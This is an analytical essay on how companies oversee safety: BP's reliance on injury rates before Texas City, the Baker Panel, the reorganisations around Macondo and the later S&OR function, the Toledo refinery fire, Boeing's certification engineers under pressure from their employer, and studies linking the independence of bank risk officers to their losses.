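Averaging results across refineries can hide a bad refinery even when every figure is accurate. If four refineries complete 95% of their inspections on time and a fifth completes 60%, the average is 88%. A director who sees only the average might ask every refinery for a small improvement when the fifth needs urgent help.

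### Why the injury rate improved

BP's main safety figure was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. At 2,000 hours per worker, this is

injury rate = injuries × 200,000 / hours worked.

A refinery with 1,800 workers has 3.6 million working hours a year, so 36 injuries give a rate of 2 per 200,000 hours. Suppose a campaign on ladders and seat belts halves the injuries, so the rate falls to 1. Meanwhile, worn pipes and missed inspections quadruple the yearly chance of an explosion, from 0.5% to 2%. There is still a 90% chance of five years without an explosion, and during those years the managers will see only the lower injury rate.

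Averaging over many years would not solve the problem. If an explosion injured 100 people, the higher risk would add 1.5 injuries a year on average, while the campaign would prevent 18. BP also counted a death as a single injury, so three deaths in 2004 affected the rate no more than three broken wrists would have.

In July 2004 the Texas City refinery told BP's head of refining and marketing that its injury rate was the best ever. But leaks and other releases of material had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the share of process safety actions completed had fallen from 95% to 79%. The refinery's process safety manager said that completion had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Cost measures then made up half of the bonus, and the injury rate, the only safety measure, made up a tenth.

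BP had reason to know that the number of days people missed through injury was a poor guide to process safety. Its own engineers, including Texas City's process safety manager, had warned of this in an article they published after three serious incidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

A BP vice-president told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving. These executives also knew about the deaths and the overdue safety actions, but they gave too much weight to the injury rates.

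### The Baker Panel's review

In August 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to appoint an independent panel. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it. Its members included Frank Bowman, a former director of Naval Reactors, and Nancy Leveson, who had modelled the decline of NASA's technical authority. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined BP's oversight and safety culture at its five US refineries. Its charter barred it from assigning blame or investigating the cause of the explosion.

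The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages. They also surveyed the refineries' workers, and 7,451 of 10,298 (72%) responded. The survey asked for views on 65 statements, including one about whether workers bothered to report minor incidents. No other company had used the survey, so the panel could compare BP's refineries with one another but not with the rest of the industry. The panel thought BP's managers should pay particular attention wherever more than 25% of answers were negative. It is worrying if 30% of workers think their colleagues hide leaks, even though a 70% positive score might please a company in a survey of job satisfaction.

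Outside engineers spent two weeks at each of four refineries. For Texas City, the panel relied mainly on a separate audit that BP had agreed to in a settlement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety.

At the Whiting refinery in Indiana, the engineers found an urgent hazard in a tower's rupture disks, thin plates that burst to let excess pressure reach a relief valve. A disk bursts when the difference in pressure between its two sides is high enough. If 20 pounds per square inch are trapped behind a disk designed to burst at a difference of 50, the pressure in the tower must reach 70 before the disk bursts. Seven of the tower's eight disks had pressure behind them, and operators had recorded this in their logs every quarter for two years. BP fixed the problem quickly once the engineers pointed it out.

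The panel was less independent in other respects. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt acknowledged that BP had funded the panel. BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers, but not those with hourly workers. BP also withheld some documents, and nobody ran a general search of its emails for the panel.

These limits may help explain why the two investigations differ on the role of cost-cutting. The Baker Panel said it lacked the information to tell whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety to save money. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which quoted many internal emails and budget papers, concluded that cost-cutting had damaged process safety at Texas City. Both can be right, because a general budget cut can harm safety without anyone intending it.

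### What each body wanted the board to do

The panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. Between 1999 and 2005, the board's ethics and environment committee received annual reports that covered the condition of plants and the risks managers had identified. But the board had not made sure that managers put an effective process safety system in place.

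Five of the panel's proposals bear directly on oversight:

- **Leadership.** The board and senior executives should set goals for process safety and back them with their own decisions.
- **Indicators.** Executives and the board should receive both leading indicators, such as inspections completed on time, and lagging ones, such as leaks.
- **Auditing.** BP should set up an effective system of process safety audits. The panel thought the existing audits relied too much on BP's own staff and concentrated on legal compliance.
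- **Board monitoring.** The board should follow the refineries' progress and report on it publicly.
- **An independent monitor.** For at least five years, an outsider should report to the board annually on whether BP was carrying out the recommendations.

Counts of completed safety actions and counts of leaks are most useful together. Texas City had what investigators called a "check the box" habit, in which staff signed off safety steps they had not done. A refinery could therefore raise its completion rate without becoming safer. If completed actions and leaks both increase, directors have reason to check whether the actions were really carried out.

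BP's audits had already found serious problems, so better audits would not have been enough. In early 2004, its internal auditors reviewed 35 audits from across the company and reported poor control of major hazards. The head of refining and marketing responded by telling unit leaders to concentrate on vehicle safety and rules for hazardous work. BP also needed someone outside refining to say that this response did not address the main problem, and the panel's proposals gave that job to the board.

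The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint an additional non-executive director with professional experience of refinery operations and process safety, and to put that person on the board's ethics and environment committee. Such a director might have asked why a report on refinery safety contained so little about leaks. But expertise would have helped little while the reports omitted major accidents, and other directors might have left all the difficult questions to the expert. The two bodies' proposals therefore work best together, because the monitor brings in outside information and the expert director helps the board understand it.

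### The monitor and the $87 million fine

BP gave the monitor's job to Duane Wilson, a retired oil refining executive who had served on the panel. He knew its reasoning and did not depend on refinery managers for promotion. But he had helped write the recommendations he was assessing BP against, which made him less suited to judge whether they were right.

In a 2005 settlement with OSHA, BP paid a $21 million fine for 301 violations at Texas City and agreed to correct the hazards. In October 2009, OSHA proposed a further fine of about $87 million, mostly for hazards it believed BP had not corrected as the settlement required, and the rest for alleged new violations. BP contested the findings.

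The proposed fine shows why a board should not rely on one source of safety information. A monitor may report real progress with indicators and training while a regulator finds that particular valves are still unsafe. The fine does not prove that the panel's recommendations had failed, since a company can improve its oversight and still have many old relief systems to repair.

### Sound remedies with too narrow a scope?

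One criticism of the Baker Panel is that its remedies were sound but applied only to refining. The scope was narrow because the panel's charter covered five US refineries, and its recommendations followed the charter. BP already had evidence of a wider problem. The 2004 internal review covered several parts of the company, including exploration and production, and found weak leadership or accountability in 28 of the 35 business units. The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for exploration and production, which the monitor did not cover, when it exploded in 2010.

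In April 2007, the Department of Energy (2007) sent its own facilities a summary of the lessons, saying that safety culture and process safety management mattered there too. BP's board could have asked for similar indicators and an outside monitor in exploration without waiting for a panel to recommend them.

Even within refining, it is harder to show that the remedies were sound. BP had struggled to pass lessons between its refineries before the panel reported. In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City explosion, workers at Whiting also overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up, causing a fire. Much later, a fatal fire broke out at Toledo, another of the five refineries the panel had examined. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the agency's report on that fire referred back to Texas City. One accident so long afterwards is weak evidence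 about the panel's work, but it is a reason not to assume that refining's safety problems have been solved.

The remedies also suit slow decisions better than quick ones. A well-informed board might have rejected the 25% budget cut, which took months to plan, but it could not have stopped the tower from starting up with a faulty gauge on a Wednesday morning. BP's rules already required a safety review before start-up, with senior managers confirming that non-essential people had left the area, but nobody carried it out. None of the panel's ten headline recommendations gave anyone outside the refinery's management the power to refuse a start-up until that review was complete.

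## Embedded safety staff with power to intervene: BP after 2010

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean, killing eleven workers. Bob Dudley, who became BP's chief executive that October, gave the company's safety specialists a reporting line that ended with him. He also placed many of them inside the operating units and let them intervene in the units' work.

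About three weeks before the blowout, BP had already separated its drilling engineers' reporting line from that of the managers who ran the wells. The change seems to have left people less sure who was in charge.

### The reorganisation of April 2010

Under BP's old arrangement, everyone who worked on a given well, whether in engineering or operations, reported to the same manager, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the presidential commission on the spill. At Macondo this was Ian Little, who could settle any dispute between John Guide, the head of operations, and David Sims, the head of engineering.

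In early April, BP split engineering and operations into separate groups. It promoted Sims to run operations, which made him Guide's boss instead of his equal. Gregg Walz, who had not worked on Macondo before March, replaced Sims as engineering leader. The lowest-ranking manager responsible for both groups was now Pat O'Bryan, the vice-president in charge of drilling across the Gulf.

On 17 April, Guide complained to Sims about "paranoia" among the engineering leaders and asked, "What is my authority?" Sims replied that nothing had changed, but that he or the engineering manager would get involved if Guide and Walz could not agree. Guide later said this was exactly his concern.

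Responsibility for safety standards was also unclear. A senior drilling engineer told BP's investigators he had no idea who was accountable for meeting the company's drilling safety standards, and Sims said it was more that everyone was accountable. BP's rules required a formal risk assessment of the cement used to seal the well, but nobody on the team appears to have mentioned this requirement.

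Many of the managers were also new to their jobs. Lin (2010), reporting for the Los Angeles Times from hearings in Houston, counted five senior BP officials supervising the drilling who had been in their roles for less than six months. Sims had been in his role for 18 days, and Robert Kaluza, one of BP's two supervisors on the rig, had been in his for four days.

Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* notes that BP and its contractors made nearly all the decisions that raised the risk of a blowout in the weeks after the reorganisation. This timing suggests a link but does not establish one, because a team finishing a well has to make many risky decisions in its last weeks anyway. Sims and Guide had also been quarrelling in March, when they still had the same boss. Bartlit's team said that BP had handled authority in a confusing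 way, but did not claim to know whether the new structure was better or worse than the old one.

The new structure resembled the one Hopkins recommends, in which engineers report to other engineers. But both reporting lines still ended with O'Bryan, who was responsible for drilling performance. Separating the engineers therefore disrupted BP without making them independent of commercial management.

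A company can reduce this risk by reviewing a new reporting line before it takes effect, as it would a new piece of equipment. BP's "golden rules" on managing change covered changes to the organisation as well as to drilling plans, according to *BP Decision*, a reposted page from the US offshore regulator's 2011 report. In a review at Macondo, BP could have listed the remaining decisions and named who would make each one, or postponed the change until the well was finished.

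### Checks on the rig before the blowout

In September 2009, BP's auditors found 390 overdue maintenance jobs on the Deepwater Horizon, though errors in Transocean's new maintenance software may have inflated the number. BP asked for some repairs to be made before drilling resumed, and drilling resumed five days after the audit ended. Guide or the supervisors on the rig then signed off the remaining corrections, so the people who needed the rig to keep drilling also decided when its faults had been fixed.

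BP also had cement experts, but the Macondo team could choose when to consult them. The team asked one for general advice on the type of cement, and did not contact him after 14 April or show him the laboratory results before the blowout.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) that individual performance plans had no measure of process safety. BP had been urged to track process safety after Texas City, but managers in the Gulf still had little personal incentive to do so.

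### The Safety and Operational Risk function

Dudley announced the Safety and Operational Risk function, or S&OR, on 29 September 2010, two days before he took over. Its head, Mark Bly, had led BP's own investigation of the blowout. He already ran safety and operations at head office, so the new post partly enlarged his existing one. According to Dittrick's *BP sets up safety division, restructures upstream* (2010), the unit could intervene in all aspects of BP's technical activities and would have its own experts in the operating units, including exploration projects and refineries. SHP's *BP launches new safety unit* (2010) adds that Bly would report directly to Dudley and that his staff would audit whether operations met common standards.

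Dudley also split exploration and production into three divisions, whose heads reported to him. BP later moved all its drilling into a single global organisation.

By June 2011, Bly considered S&OR fully operational. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that it was to have more than 500 specialists attached to BP's businesses. BP's *Sustainability Review 2011* reported that the whole function had close to 600 people, some recruited from nuclear power, chemicals and the armed forces. BP had 83,400 employees, so about one in 139 worked in S&OR.

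Operating unit managers remained accountable for safe operations. S&OR set the requirements they had to meet, and its staff could "assist, challenge and escalate or intervene". S&OR also had to endorse new appointments to jobs BP classed as critical to safety.

That last power could have mattered at Macondo, where many managers were new. But S&OR might have approved each of them as qualified without noticing that almost the entire chain of command had changed within a few months, unless it also looked at the team as a whole.

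### From the rig to the chief executive

Suppose a crew has cemented a well and is testing the seal by lowering the pressure inside the well. The pressure should stay down if the cement is sound, but the gauge shows that it keeps rising. The well's manager thinks the gauge is misleading and wants to carry on. An S&OR drilling specialist wants another test, which would take 12 hours. BP paid about $533,000 a day to hire the Deepwater Horizon, so on a similar rig the delay would cost roughly $267,000 in hire charges alone.

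The specialist first offers help, perhaps by suggesting a quicker way to check the gauge. If the manager refuses, she challenges him by pointing to the standard the test was meant to meet. If he still refuses, she calls her superior in S&OR, and he calls his in the drilling organisation. The dispute can then rise through both chains until it reaches Bly and the head of one of the three divisions, whose only common superior is Dudley.

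| Period | Who disagrees | First person in charge of both |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2010 | The well's operations and engineering leaders | The manager of the well |
| April 2010 | The same two leaders | The vice-president for drilling in the Gulf |
| From 2011 | The well's manager and an S&OR specialist | The chief executive |

The 2011 arrangement is slower if a dispute goes all the way to the chief executive, but few people would want to escalate a disagreement over 12 hours of rig time that far, so both sides have a reason to settle. The arrangement also gives the final decision to someone who answers for the whole company's losses, not only the drilling budget.

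BP's right to intervene is most useful if the person nearest the work can exercise it, at least for a few hours. If the specialist can halt work until someone senior decides, the manager has to persuade others that it is safe to continue. If the crew keeps working during the dispute, the well might blow out before Dudley can settle it.

The specialist must also know there is a problem. On the night of the Macondo blowout, the two BP supervisors on the rig saw unexplained pressure during a similar test. They accepted a Transocean employee's explanation that a "bladder effect" was causing it, but BP's engineers later agreed that no such effect exists. O'Bryan read the explanation in an email a few days after the blowout and replied with several lines of question marks.

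O'Bryan and Sims, both engineers, were visiting the rig during the test, but neither supervisor asked them about the reading. BP had no clear rule requiring a call to shore, and has since introduced one for this test. S&OR would have the same weakness if its specialists waited to be asked for their opinion. For the most dangerous steps, the safer rule is that work cannot continue until the specialist has seen the result.

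### Working beside the people you check

Embedded staff can notice things a visiting inspector would miss. They hear about a faulty gauge over lunch, watch a test as it happens, and know which procedures the crew usually skips. At Davis-Besse, an embedded specialist could have looked at the reactor head instead of relying on paperwork.

The drawback of embedding safety staff is that they may come to think like the unit they check, especially if they rely on its managers for information and goodwill. A specialist who has seen 50 abnormal pressure readings turn out to be harmless may not object when the next one appears.

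Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an embedded specialist notices 80% of serious problems and a visiting inspector notices 30%. If the inspector objects to 95% of the problems he notices, he raises 28.5% of all serious problems. The specialist raises more than he does if she objects to more than about 36% of the problems she notices. If she objects to 60%, she raises 48% of all serious problems.

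A company can use both. If the two work independently, together they would raise about 63%. But the specialist's familiarity with the unit may eventually affect what she notices as well as what she says, as it did at NASA when managers stopped seeing foam strikes as dangerous. Moving specialists between units every few years would help, though they would lose some local knowledge.

BP's S&OR combined embedded specialists with a central audit team that visited the more hazardous sites more often. By the end of 2011, the team had completed 150 audits and asked for more than 16,000 corrections, of which the units had closed about 12,200, or 76%. These figures show a lot of activity but don't account for severity, since a missing handrail and a faulty blowout preventer would each count as one correction.

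### What BP stopped, and what it paid for

In June 2011, Dudley gave examples of what the new approach had achieved. BP had shut down a production platform to repair the pumps that supply water for fighting fires, and closed a producing field for work on its pipelines. It had also turned away some drilling rigs that did not meet its standards and was negotiating changes to others.

The first two examples are more impressive because shutting a platform that is already earning money tests S&OR's authority more than refusing a rig that has not started work. But Dudley did not say whether the local managers had objected. If they had wanted to close the platform anyway, S&OR's authority may have made little difference. It would be more informative to know how often S&OR asked for a shutdown and how often a manager or Dudley himself refused.

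BP also said it wanted its operations, over time, to manage their own risks well enough that central intervention would be unnecessary. But a year with no interventions would be as hard to interpret as a year with no escalations at a nuclear plant.

In the pay review that came with S&OR, BP looked at how it rewarded business performance, with the aim of encouraging safety and risk management, according to HR Magazine's *BP to link health and safety to reward following Macondo 'incident'*. By the end of 2011, BP had added expectations about safety leadership to its leaders' personal targets and assessments.

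Process safety still affects bonuses at BP. According to the company's annual report for 2025, that year's bonus scorecard included the number of serious process safety events, but cuts in structural costs made up a quarter of it. The result was 1.63 out of a possible 2, which the board's pay committee reduced by about 2.5%, to 1.59, because of deaths during the year.

Four people died in 2025 while working for BP's US retail business, two of them hit by vehicles while giving roadside assistance, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Such deaths are not counted as process safety events, which fell that year. A company needs to track both deaths and process safety events, and people who benefit from low numbers should not decide which incidents are included.

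### Did process safety improve?

BP's early figures give some support to Hopkins's claim that process safety improved under the new design. The table shows "losses of primary containment", which are leaks and other escapes of material from the equipment meant to hold it. The last column divides them by hours worked to adjust roughly for the size of the business.

| Year | Losses of containment | Hours worked (millions) | Losses per million hours |
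|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 658 | 440 | 1.50 |
| 2009 | 537 | 390 | 1.38 |
| 2010 | 418 | 423 | 0.99 |
| 2011 | 361 | 374 | 0.97 |

The number of losses fell by 45% over the three years, but most of the fall came before S&OR was fully working. It dropped by 36% between 2008 and 2010, and by another 14% in 2011. Per hour worked, losses fell by only about 2% in 2011, though the 2010 hours probably included a lot of work on the oil spill, which would make that year's rate look better than it was.

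BP was also getting smaller. In 2010 it received $17 billion from selling businesses, including oil and gas fields in the United States, Canada and Egypt, although some of this was deposits on sales it had not yet completed. Selling a leaking field would have reduced the number of leaks BP reported, even if the field kept leaking under its new owner.

More recent figures cover only the more serious events. The oil industry sorts process safety events into tiers, with the worst in tier 1 and the next worst in tier 2. In its annual report for 2025, BP counted 27 events in these two tiers, down from 38 in 2024. These totals can't be compared directly with the 361 losses of 2011, because the older figure included many small leaks.

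The fall from 38 to 27 could also be luck. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, there would be about an 11% chance that 27 or fewer of the 65 events happened in 2025. A longer run of falling counts would be more convincing, but other oil companies may also have improved over the same period. To credit S&OR, one would have to compare BP with similar companies that kept their safety staff inside the business units.

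Even a reliable trend in the number of leaks would be of little use for estimating the chance of another blowout like Macondo, which accounted for at most one of the 418 leaks that BP recorded in 2010.

### The function after Dudley's first reforms

In November 2012, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that BP planned to return to a more decentralised structure to give Dudley more time for strategy and growth, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *BP Reorganizing Production Operations* (2012). This would not necessarily have weakened S&OR, but a safety function whose final appeal is to the chief executive depends on him having time to hear it.

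BP widened the scope of its senior safety job in 2020. That March, it appointed Fawaz Bitar senior vice-president for health, safety, environment and carbon, a post he still held in November 2025, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Biography* (2025). Bitar had spent seven years as BP's head of global operations and has a doctorate on human performance in safety management.

His title ranks below that of Bly, who was an executive vice-president. His job also covers carbon emissions, which could compete with safety for his attention. The main innovations of 2010 were the safety staff's power to halt work and their head's direct line to the chief executive. It remains unclear whether either survived the reorganisation.

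### The deaths at Toledo

On 20 September 2022, a fire at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. It was the deadliest accident at a refinery run by BP since Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its investigation as *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

A leak that morning had forced part of the refinery to shut down, and the rest became unstable. During the day a tower overflowed with naphtha, a flammable liquid, which ran into a drum that normally held only gas for the refinery's furnaces. A control room operator radioed the brothers to drain the drum as fast as they could. They released the naphtha onto the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud and caught fire.

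Control-room staff had received 3,712 alarms in about 12 hours, an average of 52 every ten minutes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers more than ten in ten minutes too many for a person to handle. It thought the operators might have noticed the overflow in time to stop it if they had received fewer alarms.

The Board also blamed weak safeguards against overflows and the refinery's reliance on people to step in when equipment failed. A related incident had occurred in the same part of the refinery in 2019. BP investigated it but developed no new safety measures, Chemistry World reported.

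This missed warning reflects worse on BP's safety design than the mistakes made on the day. An embedded specialist could easily have been off shift, or as overwhelmed as everyone else, during the 12 hours of alarms. But safety staff had about three years after the 2019 incident to ask why the refinery still lacked a reliable way to prevent an overflow. If they did ask, nobody acted in time. The Board's list of causes does not show whether they lacked the information, the authority or the will.

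Nobody shut down the refinery on the day either, or put the process into a safer holding state, and the Board counted this failure as a contributing cause. It recommended a policy that clearly lets employees stop work they think is unsafe, with regular training and special emphasis on alarm floods. The recommendation was addressed to the Ohio Refining Company because BP had sold its share of the refinery in February 2023.

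## Who appoints, pays and ranks safety staff

BP's embedded specialists had their own reporting line, but that protects people only if the managers they check cannot punish them in other ways. A company can cut a safety team's budget, hold down an engineer's salary, pass her over for promotion, put her on a redundancy list or dismiss her. If she expects to be penalised later for refusing something, that can be enough to stop her refusing, even if nobody gives her an improper order.

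Boeing is a good case to study because some engineers on its payroll represent its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

Congress has allowed the FAA to delegate some of its work since the 1920s. Boeing received its current type of permission, an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2009. The best description of how it works is in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, from an expert panel that Congress required after two 737 MAX crashes.

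Suppose Boeing's designers want approval for a new pump. They prepare test results to show that it meets the regulations, and a member of Boeing's ODA unit decides whether the evidence is good enough. Her approval counts as the FAA's. While she makes that decision, she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. She may also do ordinary work for Boeing, provided it does not conflict with her work for the FAA.

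The unit has more than 1,000 members, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. The arrangement gives the FAA access to specialists who know the aircraft well, but their careers depend on the company whose work they judge.

Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. According to Gates, in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*, Boeing's engineers had largely failed to tell FAA engineers about changes to the aircraft's flight control system, and their own safety assessments had missed fatal flaws.

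### What the unit's members told surveys

In November 2016, while certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its ODA staff, and more than 520 took part. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX, which drew on a copy of the survey from a whistleblower, says that 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. Staff blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role.

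When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he replied that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure. But knowing how to report it is of little use to employees who fear the consequences, and 29% in the same survey were worried about them, according to DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation.

Boeing surveyed the unit again in 2019. In 2022 it hired Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, to run another survey, which 71% of just over 1,000 engineers completed.

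| Year of Boeing's survey | Reported pressure or interference | Worried about retaliation or other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | 44% | 37% |
| 2022 | 14% | 24% |

Between 2019 and 2022, reports of interference fell by about two-thirds, but worry about retaliation fell by only about a third. One explanation is that managers had stopped pressuring staff openly but still controlled their pay and careers. Soltes's explanation was that veteran engineers had "lingering doubt" and wanted evidence that the culture had changed. He also said that about 20% of employees at any large multinational typically report such fears. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, told Gates that 24% was a terrible result. Dostert's standard seems better here, because these employees were standing in for a regulator.

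The surveys may also have worded their questions differently, which would make their figures less comparable. In 2022, 29% of the engineers did not answer. If some of them stayed silent because they distrusted the company, the true level of fear was higher than reported.

In the FAA's own 2021 survey, 35% of respondents raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. But CBS News reported that the agency had questioned only 32 of roughly 1,400 unit members. Even if it picked them at random, the true share could have been from about 20% to 52%.

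### New reporting lines and a law against interference

The FAA (2020) alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019, employees in two Boeing ODA units reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions. It also accused other Boeing managers of putting undue pressure on unit members in South Carolina. The members still checked that each aircraft was safe before issuing its certificate. Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle these allegations and another case (FAA, 2021).

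In 2019, Boeing's board decided that all the company's engineers should report up to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. This resembles the functional reporting that Hopkins recommends, but the people who designed an aircraft still belonged to the same engineering organisation as those who certified it. In 2021, Boeing separated the administration of its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) from both the design engineers and the business units. It also created the post of chief aerospace safety officer, reporting to the chief engineer.

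In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress made it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with an ODA unit member's work, and allowed civil penalties against individual supervisors. FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* gives the Act's two definitions of interference. One is "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the member improperly. The other is giving the member duties that conflict with her work for the FAA.

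A manager probably breaks this law by telling an engineer to sign or lose her bonus. Giving her a mediocre appraisal six months later, without an explicit threat, may not break it, because the definition does not mention pay or ranking and a quiet decision is hard to call blatant.

### Budget, salary, promotion, redundancy and dismissal

The expert panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. In its February 2024 report, the panel said that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". Furlough rankings help the company decide whom to let go first when it cuts staff.

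A company can weaken a whole safety unit through its **budget** without cutting anyone's pay. FAA rules require Boeing to give its certification unit enough people and facilities, and the panel thought it had enough of both. But experienced members had left during the pandemic, and the panel doubted that Boeing was doing enough to replace them. The remaining experts had more certification work and less time to train their successors. NASA protects its technical authorities by funding them with money that the programmes do not control. A company's board could similarly approve the certification unit's budget and set a minimum number of experienced staff.

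A new reporting line should protect an engineer's salary, because it gives her a boss who doesn't need her signature. But some of Boeing's engineers told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure. An engineer's company supervisor, who had power over her pay and career, took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing people outside the ODA from these audits.

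Boeing had also introduced incentive pay to attract and keep unit members, but the pay could give them more to lose if they came into conflict with the company.

Promotion decisions are harder to police because nobody can prove that an engineer would otherwise have got a particular job. Unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it. Boeing set up an ombudsperson in 2022 to advise unit members, but this advice does not reverse management's decisions. Managers who controlled pay and promotion could also investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain. The panel wanted Boeing to make its investigations more independent.

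When a company ranks staff for redundancy, a manager's small grudge can lead to an engineer losing her job. Suppose a manager ranks 20 engineers and the company lays off the bottom three. One engineer would have ranked 14th, but she angered the manager by refusing to approve a test. If he marks her down slightly for teamwork and she drops to 18th, she loses her job and the colleague who would have ranked 18th keeps his. The manager can give a plausible reason for every mark. One remedy would be to have the certification unit rank its own members, without input from the people whose work they check.

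The company can also **dismiss** unit members, since they remain its employees. Banks have a clearer safeguard for their most senior risk staff. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, issued guidance in 2015 that a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the chief risk officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. A bank that removes the officer should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator. A board could not handle every personnel decision for 1,000 engineers, but it could approve these decisions for the head of their unit, who could then protect the others.

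A company can look for a pattern of retaliation even when it can't prove any single case. Suppose 10% of comparable engineers receive a poor rating each year. Among 60 engineers who refused an approval, about six should then receive a poor rating. If refusing had no effect, at least 12 would receive one by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The company would still have to check that the 60 did not differ in other ways, such as experience. The panel asked Boeing for measures of whether its protections worked and received none.

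Unit members can also lose influence while keeping their jobs and pay. FAA staff told the panel of cases in which Boeing and FAA managers reached agreements that overruled a unit member and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. Reforming Boeing's pay system would not prevent such agreements.

Senior managers' pay also affects how much they want a quick approval. Boeing had added safety measures to executive bonuses, but the panel calculated that product safety contributed only about 4% of the annual award for 2022.

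### What happened after the panel reported

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking the completion of each, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The outcome therefore depends on the quality of the FAA's own oversight. A month later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective.

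In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (FAA, 2025). In one, a Boeing employee outside the ODA pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. Boeing had separated the unit from its business managers in 2021, but the new structure did not prevent this direct pressure.

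The fine also covered hundreds of quality violations and was the most the law allowed. Boeing paid it in 2026, as BNN Bloomberg reported that September in *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The payment had not been disclosed before then, according to Ryan's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (2026). Publicity costs the FAA nothing and might worry Boeing more than the money, so not publicising the payment wasted part of the penalty. It also kept unit members from hearing that the case had ended with Boeing paying in full, which is the kind of evidence Soltes said they were waiting for.

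The FAA took over issuing final airworthiness certificates for Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and it let Boeing issue all of them again from 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks made the comparison fair, because both sets of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories in the same months. The results suggest Boeing's staff were not passing aircraft that the FAA would have rejected. But those staff knew the FAA was comparing them, which may have discouraged managers from pressuring them. The trial also covered finished aircraft, whereas the fatal mistakes on the MAX were made in approving its design. The FAA's announcement gives no figures on pay, ranking or fear of retaliation.

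### Do banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

Aircraft crashes are too rare to show whether protecting the independence of safety staff works, so researchers have looked at banks, which report their losses and whose share prices change daily. The 2007–2008 financial crisis also hit many banks at once, which made them easier to compare.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared American banks by whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher share returns and significantly higher profit relative to shareholders' equity. More conventional signs of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

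In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength of the risk function at just over 70 large American bank holding companies. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

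They measured tail risk, their main outcome, as each bank's average share return on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. Banks with a high score before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a high score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

Neither study proves that a stronger risk officer made a bank safer, because cautious banks may have been more likely to appoint one. Suppose that in a crisis 50 cautious banks each lose 20% of their value and 50 other banks each lose 40%, regardless of whom their risk officers report to. If 20 of the cautious banks and 5 of the others have a risk officer who reports to the board, those 25 banks lose an average of 24%, while the remaining 75 lose an average of 32%. The difference of eight percentage points arises only because a larger share of the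 25 banks are cautious.

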